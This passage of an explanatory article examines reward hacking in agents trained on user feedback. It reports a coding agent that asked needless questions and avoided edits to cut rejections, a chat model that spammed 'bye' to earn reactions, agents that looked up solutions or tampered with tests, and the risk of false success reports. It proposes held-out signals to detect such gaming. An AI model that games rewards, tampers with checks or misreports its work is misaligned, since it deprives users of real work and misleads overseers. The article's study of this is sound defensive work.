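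The second case matters more for anyone tracking rejections. Asking a question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward favored it even when the agent should have edited the code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Suppose an agent used to edit code for 80 of 100 requests and users rejected 16 of the edits. If it now edits code for only the 50 easiest requests and users reject five, the rejection rate falls from 20% to 10%, but users get 45 acceptable edits instead of 64.

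Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users with work to do object to behavior that an automatic test might accept. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which are hard to miss. But Cursor found through its own monitoring that the agent was asking too many questions, and then changed the reward. A user who answers one extra question may not complain, and can't see that the agent is asking other users more questions too.

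The chat model comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when training put moderate weight on Love reactions, and to 2.8% with a higher weight. Only the model trained with the higher weight began repeating the word within its responses. Lowering the weight limited the problem but didn't remove it.

None of these accounts reports that training on users' reactions made an agent falsely claim success more often. The worry is still reasonable, because coding agents already give false reports, many users don't challenge them, and a false report that users believe would get the same reward as a true one.

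Automatic tests can have the same problem. The Qwen team found that some agents looked up the published solution or tampered with the tests. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored how agents reached their answers, the share of tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that developers need to keep updating their checks as models improve.

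A company that trains on objections should therefore also track how many tasks its agent attempts, how often it asks questions and how much of its work passes tests the agent hasn't seen. It should also keep some signals out of training. For example, if the company trains its agent to avoid rejections, it can use later reverts and planted errors to check whether the agent is making fewer mistakes. If rejections fall but reverts don't, even after the usual delay before reverts appear, the agent may have learned to avoid rejections without making fewer mistakes.
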